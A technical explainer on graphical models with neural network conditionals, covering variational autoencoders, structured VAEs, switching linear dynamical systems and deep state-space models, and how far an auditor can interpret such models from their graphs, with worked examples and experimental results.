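# Graphical models with neural network conditionals and how far their structure can be audited

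## Factorizations, latent variables and neural network conditionals

A probabilistic graphical model describes a set of uncertain quantities using a graph and a collection of probability distributions. The graph has arrows showing which variables each variable directly depends on, and the distributions, one per variable, quantify those dependences. In older models, the distributions are small tables or short formulas that a person can check line by line. Since the early 2010s, researchers have increasingly replaced these with neural networks, which can handle images, speech and video that no table could hold. A person can still read the graph of such a model but mostly cannot read the distributions, because their content lies in weights, often millions of them, set by training. Anyone who has to vouch for the model therefore needs to know how much they can establish from the graph alone.

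### A small graph and its factorization

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrates the idea with a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Season takes four values and the other variables are yes-or-no. The graph has five arrows, and it corresponds to this formula, in which the upright bar means "given":

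$$P(\text{season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery}) = P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

The right-hand side is the factorization of the joint probability of all the variables. It is a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable given its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point into it.

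This product is shorter than the one given by the chain rule, which holds for any distribution. The chain rule puts the variables in some order and conditions each one on all those before it, so the last factor would be P(slippery | season, rain, sprinkler, wet). In Pearl's graph the only arrow into "slippery" comes from "wet", so the other three conditions drop out. Dropping them assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the pavement is wet, also knowing the season, the rain and the sprinkler does not help predict whether it is slippery. The season still matters, but only through its effect on whether the pavement is wet. The textbook chapter *Belief Networks* states the general rule: "Independence in the graph is indicated by missing arcs." An arrow permits a dependence of any size, including none.

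The assumptions also reduce the number of probabilities needed to specify the model. A full list for the pavement example would need 63, while the factorization needs 17. For *n* yes-or-no variables with at most *k* parents each, the tutorial *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* says the number falls from the order of 2ⁿ to the order of *n*·2ᵏ.

Each factor is, in the simplest case, a table. The same tutorial works through a nearly identical network about wet grass and sets the probability of wetness at 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and no rain falls. With invented values for the other three rows, the whole conditional for "wet" looks like this:

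| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability that the pavement is wet |
|---|---|---|
| no | off | 0.01 |
| no | on | 0.90 |
| yes | off | 0.95 |
| yes | on | 0.99 |

Anyone can read this table and dispute its entries. A gardener who knows that the sprinkler barely reaches the pavement can propose a lower number in the second row without changing any other part of the model.

### Replacing a table with a network

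Tables quickly become impractical as a variable gains parents. Ten yes-or-no parents require 1,024 rows, and a parent that varies continuously has no finite table at all. *Belief Networks* describes several substitutes, the most familiar being logistic regression, which gives each parent a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. In the chapter's example, a robot's chance of getting wet depends on rain (weight 2.0), carrying coffee (1.0), the presence of children (0.5) and wearing a coat (−1.5), with a constant of −1.0. These five numbers replace the sixteen in a table, and each is still easy to interpret. For example, the weights show that rain makes the robot more likely to get wet and a coat makes it less likely. The formula is less flexible than a table because it assumes that the influence of one parent does not depend on the others.

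A neural network removes that rigidity. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give the general recipe: the network takes the values of a variable's parents as input and outputs the parameters of that variable's distribution. The result is a neural conditional. Suppose that instruments now report rain, sprinkler flow and pavement moisture as continuous readings. A small network with sixteen hidden units could then compute the conditional for moisture:

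$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1[\text{rain, sprinkler}] + b_1), \qquad (\mu, \log\sigma) = W_2 h + b_2, \qquad \text{wet} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The first step multiplies the two readings by a grid of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. The second step turns the sixteen resulting values into the mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance) of a bell curve that the moisture reading follows. The neighbouring factors also need small changes. For example, a mean and variance of rainfall for each season replace the probability of rain.

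The factorization still has the same five factors with the same parents. Only the notation for the wetness factor changes, to p_θ(wet | rain, sprinkler), where θ stands for all the network's weights. The independences also hold, because season is not an input to the network and so no setting of the weights can make wetness depend on it directly. Pearl observes of graphs in general that their independences "remain robust to numerical imprecision". With neural conditionals, they hold before and after training, even if the network is trained badly.

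A neural network conditional has no table rows to read. The network in the example has 82 weights and constants, and none of them directly gives how wet the pavement gets when the sprinkler runs on a dry day. Kingma and Welling remark that "inside each conditional may hide a complex (deep) neural network". How much this hides depends on the parent variables. If rain and sprinkler were still yes-or-no variables, four runs of the network would recover the entire table. With two continuous readings, one can still plot the output over the plausible range and look for oddities. If a parent is an image or a list of fifty numbers, no plot can cover the possibilities, so one has to sample or analyze the network's internal parts.

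### The variational autoencoder as a graph with two nodes

So far every variable has been something an instrument could record. Many models also contain latent variables, which belong to the model but never appear in the data, so that someone has to infer them. The best-known neural example is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its ordinary form has only two nodes, a latent variable *z* and an observation *x*, with one arrow between them:

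$$p_\theta(x, z) = p(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)$$

To generate a black-and-white image, the model samples a short list of numbers, *z*, from the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution. A neural conditional called the decoder then converts *z* into a probability for each pixel, and the model samples each pixel separately. The graph has no arrows between pixels, so they are independent given *z*.

That sounds like a strong restriction, but it excludes very little. The data contain only *x*, and the distribution of *x* by itself is an average over every possible *z*:

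$$p_\theta(x) = \int p(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z)\,dz$$

Kingma and Welling point out in their 2019 tutorial that this average can contain almost arbitrary dependencies even when each factor is simple. They count this among the advantages of such models, but it also makes the graph less useful to an inspector, who can learn almost nothing about a set of images from a graph that is compatible with nearly any set.

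The integral causes a practical difficulty too. With a neural decoder nobody can compute it exactly, and without it nobody can compute the posterior p_θ(z | x), the distribution of latent values that could have produced a given image. Kingma and Welling's answer is a second network, the recognition network or encoder, written q_φ(z | x). It takes an image and outputs a mean and standard deviation for *z*, as an approximation to the posterior. The two networks train together on a single objective, which rests on an exact identity:

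$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and equals zero only when they agree. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, therefore never exceeds the log-probability of the data, and unlike that log-probability it is easy to estimate. In its most readable form it is

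$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation on the left measures reconstruction, or how probable the decoder makes the observed image when *z* is drawn from the recognition network's output for that image. The divergence on the right is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a single latent number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). The penalty is zero if the recognition network outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, but an output that is the same for every image carries no information about any of them. An output of μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3, so it improves the objective only if reconstruction improves by more than that. When a latent number doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, training tends to drive it back to the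 prior. The graph then still has an arrow from *z* to *x*, even though no information passes along it.

Training uses ordinary gradient descent with one adjustment. A random draw would block the gradient from reaching the recognition network, so the program computes the draw as *z* = μ + σε, where the noise ε is sampled independently of μ and σ, and the gradient can pass through μ and σ. In their 2013 experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough when each update used about a hundred images.

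The ELBO rewards probable reconstructions and closeness to the prior, but none of its terms concerns what *z* means. The recognition network is also separate from the factorization, with its own weights and an arrow from *x* to *z*. An analyst who looks up "the latent value" of a particular image usually reads it from this network, which may not match the model's own posterior. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is exactly this mismatch, measured as the KL divergence KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*|*x*)), where *q* is the recognition network's distribution and *p* is the model's posterior.

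### Larger graphs

A two-node graph offers little to inspect, and the models of most interest to an auditor have more structure. *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2016) proposed the structured variational autoencoder. Its latent variables form a graphical model, such as a set of clusters or a sequence of behaviours, and a neural network generates the observations from them. A deep state-space model has one latent state per time step, each depending only on the state before it, and uses neural networks for both the step from state to state and the step from state to observation. This design appears in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (2016) and in the engineering tutorial *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (2026). A deep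 probabilistic program expresses the model as code that mixes random draws with neural networks. Such programs can be written in languages such as Edward and Pyro, which *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018) compares.

### What an audit asks

The word "audit" has several meanings in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that independent outsiders verify a leading developer's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information and attention to the whole company. *Audit Cards* (2025) separates the model audit, a formal evaluation of a model or system, from audits of governance and of applications. Auditing a graphical model is close to a model audit. The auditor inspects the model to establish what it can and cannot do and what its variables stand for, beyond its average accuracy. Because this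 inspection is narrow, an auditor who has studied only a graph can easily make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which is treating one component as if it were sufficient to judge the whole.

What an auditor needs also depends on the goal of the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the interior of the audited model. The number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting answers that a developer had tampered with.

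A model with a readable graph raises four questions that are easy to confuse, and evidence that helps answer one rarely helps answer another.

We can tell which influences the model excludes by applying fixed rules for reading independences off the graph, without using any data or looking at the weights. In the pavement model, for example, season can affect slipperiness only through wetness. This is certain for the model, but not necessarily true of real pavement.

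A graph may leave out dependencies that exist in the world. Pearl's graph has no arrow from season to slipperiness, but a wet pavement may freeze in winter, and then the season affects slipperiness over and above wetness. Better estimates of the existing tables would not add the missing arrow. *Belief Networks* has a similar example, a model of household wiring whose graph implies that two particular wires can never short together. An auditor needs measurements or experiments on the house to find out whether they can.

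*Belief Networks* advises designers to document the meaning of every variable precisely enough that an all-knowing observer could say which value it takes. The chapter makes an exception for hidden variables whose values the system will learn from data, but in neural models those are often the variables that people most want to interpret. Naming such a variable in the diagram does not ensure that it represents what the name suggests. In *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders*, Siddharth, Paige and colleagues built a model with one latent variable for the identity of a handwritten digit and another for its style, and warned that without some labelled examples nothing guarantees that the two keep to those roles.

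The graph shows that wetness depends on rain and sprinkler, but not how each conditional computes its output. It does not show whether more rain means more water, or whether the network behaves sensibly in a downpour heavier than any in its training data. An auditor could read the first of these directly from a table. With a network, the auditor has to run it on chosen inputs or study its internals, and Baudart and colleagues caution that the features a hidden layer learns would take "non-trivial reverse engineering to explain in real-world terms".

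## Building a structured variational autoencoder

One way to limit this reverse engineering is to use fewer networks. In the structured variational autoencoder of Johnson and colleagues, small tables and matrices describe all the dependencies among the latent variables, and only the decoder is a neural conditional. The model was motivated by a problem in neuroscience, where researchers film mice to find out how a drug or a genetic change alters their behaviour. Specialists describe this behaviour as a series of brief, recurring actions such as darting, rearing and grooming. The relation between a mouse's pose and the hundreds of pixels in a frame is complicated, but few people need to read it. The researchers want to know the order and timing of the actions, which a table can record.

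### Three latent models

In the formulas below, *x* is an observation, *z* a continuous latent variable and *k* a discrete one. The symbol θ now stands only for the parameters of the latent model, and γ stands for the decoder weights.

The simplest version sorts observations into clusters. Each observation *n* first draws a cluster, then a point from that cluster's bell curve, and the decoder turns the point into data:

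$$k_n \sim \pi, \qquad z_n \mid k_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{k_n}, \Sigma_{k_n}), \qquad x_n \mid z_n \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m_\gamma(z_n), S_\gamma(z_n)\big)$$

Johnson and colleagues fitted this latent Gaussian mixture to points scattered along spiral arms. An ordinary Gaussian mixture can only form elliptical clusters, so it did not capture the arms. A decoder with a single Gaussian in its latent space matched the density of the points but did not group them into clusters. The combined model found clusters that followed the arms, because the decoder bends ellipses in the latent space into other shapes.

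For video, the latent points need to depend on each other through time. A linear dynamical system makes each latent state a fixed linear function of the state before it, plus noise:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The decoder is the same as before and produces one frame from each state. The eigenvalues of the matrix *A* give the timescales of the motion. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.9, for example, shrinks by a tenth at every step, so at 30 frames per second it halves in about 0.22 seconds. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes an oscillation, and their angle gives its period.

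The third version adds a discrete state that selects which linear dynamics apply. This is a switching linear dynamical system:

$$k_t \mid k_{t-1} \sim \pi_{k_{t-1}}, \qquad z_t = A_{k_t} z_{t-1} + B_{k_t} u_t$$

Apart from the starting terms, the full factorization is

$$p(k, z, x) = \prod_t p(k_t \mid k_{t-1})\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, k_t)\, p_\gamma(x_t \mid z_t)$$

For the mouse, *k* would be the current action and *z* the pose and its motion. The transition table π has one row per action, listing the probability of each action at the next frame. The diagonal entries determine how long actions last. An action that continues with probability 0.9 at each frame lasts ten frames on average, or a third of a second. The graph has no arrow from *k* to *x*, so an action can affect a frame only through the continuous state *z*. The missing arrow also makes training easier, as explained below.

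### Inferring the latent states

If the decoder were linear with Gaussian noise, the Kalman smoother could compute the exact posterior over a whole sequence in one forward and one backward pass. This works because a Gaussian prior multiplied by Gaussian-shaped evidence gives another Gaussian, a property called conjugacy. A neural decoder breaks conjugacy because the evidence that a frame provides about *z* is no longer Gaussian-shaped. The recognition network in an ordinary variational autoencoder avoids this problem by outputting the approximate posterior directly. For a sequence, it would have to learn how evidence from one frame bears on the others, even though *A* already describes this.

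Johnson and colleagues use the recognition network only to output a potential for each frame. The potential is a Gaussian-shaped summary, with a centre and a width, of the evidence about *z* from that frame alone. Because the potentials are conjugate to the prior, the Kalman smoother can combine them with the dynamics as if they came from a linear decoder.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let *z*ₜ = 0.9*z*ₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance 0.19, starting from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For frame 1, the network outputs a potential centred on 2 with variance 0.25. Multiplying the prior by this potential gives a belief with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, closer to the potential because the potential is narrower. The dynamics carry this belief forward to frame 2, where it has mean 1.44 and variance 0.35. If the potential from frame 2 is centred on 1, again with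 variance 0.25, the combined belief has mean 1.18 and variance 0.15. The backward pass then uses frame 2 to revise the estimate for frame 1 from 1.6 to about 1.47. If frame 2 were missing, the algorithm would use a flat potential and keep the predicted mean of 1.44 for that frame.

After message passing (the general name for such algorithms) has produced the posterior, training proceeds much as in any variational autoencoder. The program samples a latent path, runs the decoder on it and measures how probable the real frames are. The smoother uses only differentiable matrix operations, so the gradient can pass back from the decoder through the sampled path and the smoother to the potentials, and then to the recognition network's weights. The gradient also reaches *A* and *B*, which are used in both inference and generation.

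The switching model needs an extra loop because exact inference in it is intractable. The algorithm approximates the posterior as a product, *q*(*k*)*q*(*z*), and updates the two parts in turn. It averages the dynamics, weighted by the current probabilities of the discrete states, and runs the Kalman smoother. It then uses the resulting means and variances of *z* to recompute the discrete probabilities with the forward–backward algorithm, the equivalent procedure for discrete chains. It repeats both steps until the values settle. A researcher who looks up the mouse's action at frame 500 is therefore reading an approximation that treats the sequence of actions and the continuous path as independent given the video, although the model links them at every step.

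Discrete variables normally make neural networks hard to train, because gradients can't pass through a choice between categories. Bendekgey, Hope and Sudderth (2023) point out in *Unbiased Learning of Deep Generative Models with Structured Discrete Representations* that the structured design avoids this problem. Training needs samples only of the variables that feed directly into the decoder, which are all continuous here. Message passing handles the discrete variables through their probabilities.

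### The surrogate objective and its bound

The procedure involves two objectives. Treating the decoder weights as fixed numbers for simplicity, the true one is the ELBO for this model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)q(z)}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta)\,p(z \mid \theta)\,p_\gamma(x \mid z)}{q(\theta)\,q(z)}\right]$$

The parameters θ have a distribution here because Johnson and colleagues put priors on them too, so that training produces a range of plausible values for *A* instead of a single one. The surrogate objective replaces the decoder with the potentials:

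$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)q(z)}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta)\,p(z \mid \theta)\,\exp\{\psi_\phi(z; x)\}}{q(\theta)\,q(z)}\right]$$

In the Gaussian case ψ is a quadratic function of *z* whose coefficients come from the recognition network. Message passing finds the *q*\*(*z*) that maximizes the surrogate. With θ held fixed, this is simply the prior times the potentials, rescaled to a proper distribution. The program then inserts *q*\* into the true objective and takes a gradient step on that. Calling the result the SVAE objective, after the model's usual abbreviation, we have

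$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \max_{q(z)} \mathcal{L} \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVAE}}$$

The surrogate therefore only determines the approximate posterior, which is then evaluated with the true ELBO. Poor potentials loosen the bound, but it remains valid. The right-hand inequality can become an equality if the potentials match the decoder's log-probability as a function of *z*, which would require that function to be quadratic. It generally isn't quadratic when the decoder is nonlinear, so some gap remains even after perfect training.

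Johnson and colleagues update the latent model's parameters with natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the parameter values move, which is a poor guide to how much the distribution changes. Shifting a mean by 0.1 barely affects a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but it moves one with a standard deviation of 0.01 somewhere else entirely. The natural gradient rescales each step by the change in the distribution. For conjugate models it takes a very simple form, to which the SVAE adds one term:

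$$\tilde\nabla_\eta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVAE}} = \big(\eta^0 + \mathbb{E}_{q^*(z)}[s(z)] - \eta\big) + \text{correction}$$

Here η are the current parameters of *q*(θ), η⁰ are those of its prior, and *s*(*z*) are the statistics of the latent path that matter for θ, such as products of successive states. Without the correction, a full step would set η to η⁰ plus the expected statistics, as in textbook Bayesian updating. The correction is needed because *q*\* maximizes the surrogate, not the true objective.

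To test the benefit of natural gradients, they trained a linear dynamical version on 80 synthetic sequences of a dot bouncing across a one-dimensional image. Training was much faster with natural gradients, at an untuned step size of 0.1, than with ordinary ones. Ordinary gradients at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.05 produced invalid values for some matrices that, like covariances, must stay positive definite.

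### The mouse study and its parameter count

The main demonstration used depth video of mice, filmed from above with a Microsoft Kinect. Johnson and colleagues took eight 20-minute recordings, each of a different mouse, at 30 frames per second, for a total of 288,000 frames. They reduced each frame to 30 by 30 pixels. The decoder and the recognition network each had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the latent state had 10 dimensions.

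The linear dynamical version came first. Images decoded from a regular grid of latent points changed smoothly from one body pose to another, and the model could continue a video for a short time from its opening frames. The switching version came next, with 30 discrete states. Many of the clips assigned to a given state looked alike, and one state collected moments when a mouse came down from rearing. The evidence for these behavioural units is a set of example clips, chosen to have about the median duration for their state. The states were not scored against labels made by human observers. The clips are enough to show that the states group similar movements, but not how often a state labelled "fall from rear" is active when the mouse is doing something else.

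Counting parameters makes clear how much of this model a person could read. In the linear version, *A* and *B* are 10 by 10 matrices and hold 200 numbers between them. The decoder takes the 10 latent values through two layers of 200 units to 900 pixels:

| Part of the decoder | Weights and constants |
|---|---|
| Latent state to first hidden layer | 10 × 200 + 200 = 2,200 |
| First to second hidden layer | 200 × 200 + 200 = 40,200 |
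| Second hidden layer to pixel means | 200 × 900 + 900 = 180,900 |
| Total | 223,300 |

That is more than 1,100 times as many numbers as the dynamics have, and it covers only the pixel means, not the variances. The switching version has 30 pairs of matrices, or 6,000 numbers, and a transition table with 900 more. An analyst can still check whether each of those 900 probabilities is a plausible rate for one action to follow another.

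The small part can't be interpreted on its own, however. A researcher can tell from an eigenvalue of *A* that some component of the motion fades within a fifth of a second, but needs the decoder to connect that component to a head, a tail or the camera angle. Making that connection requires generating images or looking at clips, and names such as "rearing" come from that inspection. Whether other clusters or dynamics would have fitted the same video equally well is a separate question about identifiability.

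### Repairs to the training method

The design attracted interest but few users. Lin, Hubacher and Khan (2018), in *Variational Message Passing with Structured Inference Networks*, objected that it was hard to implement and tune. At every training step the inner message-passing loop had to run almost to its optimum, and the efficiency depended on a conjugate prior. Their alternative gives the inference side a graphical model of its own:

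$$q(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{Z}(\phi)} \Big[\prod_t q\big(z_t \mid f_\phi(x_t)\big)\Big]\, q(z \mid \phi_{\mathrm{PGM}})$$

The first factor contains the network's evidence from each observation. The second has the same form as the latent prior, such as a linear dynamical system, but has its own parameters. Gradients become simpler because the approximate posterior no longer depends on the generative parameters. On the spiral data, the method converged faster than the original and ended at about the same performance. The method can also handle some non-conjugate priors. Lin and colleagues used a mixture of Student's *t* distributions, whose heavy tails tolerate outliers, with an ordinary Gaussian mixture for inference. This model's test error with 70% outliers in the data was lower than the Gaussian version's with 10%. All their experiments used small data sets, the larger of which had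 5,000 two-dimensional points.

The separate parameters make the model harder to inspect. One set of dynamics generates sequences and another helps infer latent states from them. Nothing forces the two sets to be equal, so reading the first does not fully explain the inferred states.

Bendekgey and colleagues kept the original link between prior and inference and worked on the optimization. The 2016 paper derives the correction term in the natural gradient, but they found that its training procedure omitted the term, which biased the updates. They restored it and computed it automatically. They also reduced the memory needed to send gradients back through the alternating loop of the switching model, so that the program no longer has to store every iteration. At convergence another iteration changes nothing, and this condition alone determines how the solution responds to a small change in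 the parameters. Their program can therefore compute the gradient from the converged solution. In a test with 50 discrete states, 16 latent dimensions and 250 time steps, their parallel version processed batches of 128 sequences, while storing the iterations exhausted 48 gigabytes of memory with batches of 64.

A third problem was that switching models can collapse to a single discrete state during training. Bendekgey and colleagues reduced the risk by training a plain variational autoencoder first, fitting the graphical model to its latent values and only then training everything together. When they used the method of Lin and colleagues to train a switching model of human motion, the model did collapse. They trace this to the method's inference step, which fits the continuous path with non-switching dynamics, so training favors a model that doesn't switch. The graph doesn't show the collapse,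 just as it doesn't show an unused latent number in an ordinary variational autoencoder, so an auditor needs to count how often the trained model uses each state before interpreting any of them.

In the version that did not collapse, sitting mostly corresponded to one state, and walking mostly corresponded to a regular cycle of several states. Sequences of people posing or taking photographs mixed many states that also occurred in other actions.

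### Five ways to build the recognition network

The graphical machinery may not be worth using in inference at all, because a large enough recognition network could in principle learn to do the smoothing itself. *Revisiting Structured Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao and Linderman, 2023) compared the structured approach with four alternatives. Three use a recurrent neural network (RNN), which passes information along the sequence in both directions, and the fourth uses a convolutional network, which processes a window of limited length.

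Their first data came from randomly generated linear dynamical systems, for which the true log-probability is computable. The structured method was the most consistent, and its lead grew with more dimensions and noisier observations. These are the ELBOs for the two largest systems, where higher is better:

| Recognition method | How it forms the posterior over the latent path | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
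|---|---|---|---|
| Structured (SVAE) | Potentials from single frames, combined by Kalman smoothing | −2.599 | −3.419 |
| RNN, mean field | Separate mean and variance for each step | −4.317 | −4.781 |
| RNN, linear | Each state depends linearly on the one before | −4.331 | −4.665 |
| RNN, nonlinear | Each state depends on earlier ones through a network | −4.697 | −6.395 |
| Convolutional, linear | As the linear RNN, but from a limited window | −4.387 | −7.005 |
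| *True log-probability* | | −1.905 | −2.039 |

The data suited the structured method because its prior has the same form as the system that generated them. The linear RNN could represent the exact posterior but still fell far short, because of the difficulty of learning the right weights from limited data and not a lack of flexibility.

The structured method was also fast. A Kalman smoother can run in parallel across time steps because two successive linear steps combine into one. A parallel computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Zhao and Linderman used the software library *Dynamax*, which provides this algorithm, and *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) lists structured variational autoencoders among the models that benefit from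 it. On one graphics processor, Zhao and Linderman measured a speedup of almost ten times over the faster RNN methods, though the convolutional network was slightly faster still.

### The pendulum experiment

The same researchers then studied a nonlinear system, a swinging pendulum. They rendered 100 noisy films of it, each with 100 frames of 24 by 24 pixels. A single frame shows the pendulum's angle but not its speed, so a model can reconstruct every frame perfectly without representing speed. The model needs both angle and speed to predict later frames.

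To encourage the models to learn the motion, Zhao and Linderman hid a continuous block of up to 40% of each sequence during training and required the models to reconstruct the hidden frames as well as the visible ones. In the structured model, this only requires leaving out the potentials for the hidden frames, and training worked with masks from the start. The RNN methods failed under heavy early masking, so they first needed 10 to 100 passes through the complete data.

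Masking lowered every method's ELBO but improved its predictions. With five latent dimensions, the structured model's ELBO fell from −0.2763 to −0.3015, while its score for predicting the second half of a sequence from the first rose from −0.1910 to −0.1558. Choosing between these two models by ELBO would therefore favor the one without masking, which had learned the pendulum's motion less well.

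The comparison between methods supports the same conclusion. The masked models had similar ELBOs, from −0.3015 to −0.2886, and the structured model predicted best even though its ELBO was at the bottom of that range. To see what the latent states contained, Zhao and Linderman used them in linear regressions to predict the pendulum's true angle and angular velocity. With three latent dimensions, the structured model's states explained almost all the variation in velocity, and no other method's states captured it. With two dimensions, no method's states captured velocity.

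All these models share one graph, a chain of latent states with an arrow from each state to its frame. A reader can't tell from the graph or the ELBO whether the latent state includes velocity. The difference between the models came from the recognition network, which is not part of the factorization. A plausible explanation is that an RNN can carry information between frames itself, so there is little need to store velocity in *z*. In the structured model, the recognition network processes one frame at a time, so information from one frame can affect the estimate of another only through the latent dynamics. The regression detects only linearly encoded velocity, so a model with a low score may still encode velocity nonlinearly.

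### What a simple prior costs

Bendekgey and colleagues were the first to compare structured variational autoencoders with strong sequence models on real data. The table shows their results on human motion capture data, which has 84 measurements per time step. The likelihood column gives a lower bound on the log-probability of test data. The sample score is a version of the Fréchet inception distance, which uses features from a classifier to compare generated sequences with real ones. Lower sample scores are better.

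| Model | Approximate parameters | Likelihood bound | Sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, switching | 100,000 | 2.39 | 12.3 |
| Structured, linear | 100,000 | 2.28 | 34.0 |
| Deep Kalman smoother | 300,000 | 2.31 | 136 |
| Stochastic recurrent network | 500,000 | 2.94 | 62.7 |
| Transformer-based | 1.4 million | 2.82 | 421 |

The structured models have clearly lower likelihoods than the recurrent network and the transformer. The gap was similar on recorded speech, with 1.54 for the switching model against 1.94 and 1.88. But the linear dynamics may not be the main cause. The recurrent network predicts each observation from the actual previous observation as well as from the latent state, so its graph has an extra arrow that bypasses the latent variables. A body hardly moves in one short time step, which makes the previous frame an excellent predictor. The deep Kalman smoother has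 neural dynamics but lacks this shortcut, and its likelihood of 2.31 on the motion data is no better than the switching model's. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to requiring all information to go through *z*, rather than to the linear dynamics. An auditor would want to keep that requirement, since otherwise the latent states would not account for the model's predictions.

The ranking is reversed on sample scores. The recurrent network was good at predicting one step ahead but sometimes drifted into unrealistic motion when continuing from its own output. Good optimization also mattered. A switching model trained by the 2016 procedure had nearly the same likelihood bound, 2.36, but a sample score of 34.6.

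The limits of linear dynamics are easiest to see when the latent space is small. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, angle and velocity, but for large swings no 2-by-2 matrix describes how they change. A linear model can compensate with extra dimensions, and one was enough in Zhao and Linderman's experiment. The latent state then no longer corresponds one-to-one with the physical quantities, so a regression is needed to recover them. *RAMP* (2026) reports a similar test with two latent dimensions, using a nonlinear regression to look for the true state. The regression recovered the angle almost perfectly from the structured autoencoder's latent states, but it explained 20% of the variance in velocity on the training data. On new data, it predicted velocity worse than a constant guess, with an R² of −0.19.

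*RAMP* replaces the matrix arithmetic of message passing with small neural networks, one for each type of message, and has no decoder. It trains each latent variable to make the groups of observations on its different sides independent of each other, as the graph requires. In the pendulum test, this raised the R² for velocity on new data to 0.64. The approach also tolerated some errors in the graph. When the researchers scrambled parts of a tree-shaped model, the latent variables that still separated the observations into the correct groups stayed just as accurate, even if the branches around them were wrong. But *RAMP* has no matrix *A* whose eigenvalues can be inspected, because the relation between neighbouring latent variables exists only in the message networks.

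Other recent work still uses the graph to guide inference but tries to do so with less computation. *Amortized Structural Variational Inference* (Fan, Padilla and colleagues, 2026) addresses two sources of error in recognition networks. The variational gap is the difference between the true posterior and the best approximation of the form the network outputs, and it can be large when the network outputs an independent distribution for each latent variable. The amortization gap is the further loss that arises because one network serves all observations and does not find the best output for each. The paper's networks take in information from each latent variable's neighbours in the model. In simulations and on real data, this reduced both gaps and matched the accuracy of full structured inference with less computation. Ko and Domke (2026) train a single inference network that takes a model's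 description as input, so that it also works for priors and likelihoods it has not encountered before. In their tests, its accuracy was comparable to that of NUTS, a standard sampling algorithm.

Switching linear models are still used in neuroscience, and *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) covers several variants for brain recordings. They approximate a curved system with straight pieces, called regimes, each with a readable matrix. More regimes fit better but leave more matrices to interpret, and the discrete and continuous parts of the model may not be equally reliable. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared exact likelihood training with several variational autoencoder methods in a synthetic test with ten dimensions and four regimes. The autoencoder methods accurately identified the active regime at each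 moment, but their continuous latent values were much further from the true ones. An analyst using such a model therefore has more reason to trust the sequence of regimes than the coordinates in which each regime's matrix is written.

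## Building a deep state-space model

A switching model approximates curved motion with straight pieces. A deep state-space model instead uses one neural network to compute each latent state from the one before, and the network can represent the curve directly. The graph is the same chain as in a linear dynamical system, and if someone acts on the system, each action has an arrow to the next state. Writing *u* for actions from here on (it stood for noise in the linear models), the factorization is

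$$p(z_{1:T}, x_{1:T} \mid u_{1:T-1}) = p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\,p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

The factors are the initial state, the transition and the emission. Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015), in *Deep Kalman Filters*, made the last two neural:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(G(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1}),\, S(z_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\big), \qquad x_t \sim \Pi\big(F(z_t)\big)$$

*G*, *S* and *F* are neural networks, and Π is a distribution that suits the data, such as yes-or-no probabilities for diagnoses. If *G* and *F* are matrices and *S* is constant, this becomes the model behind the classical Kalman filter. Krishnan and colleagues had medical records in mind, where *z* is the patient's condition, *x* is the diagnoses and laboratory results, and *u* is the prescriptions. For such data, the graph encodes the substantial medical assumption that a drug can affect later test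 results only by changing the patient's condition.

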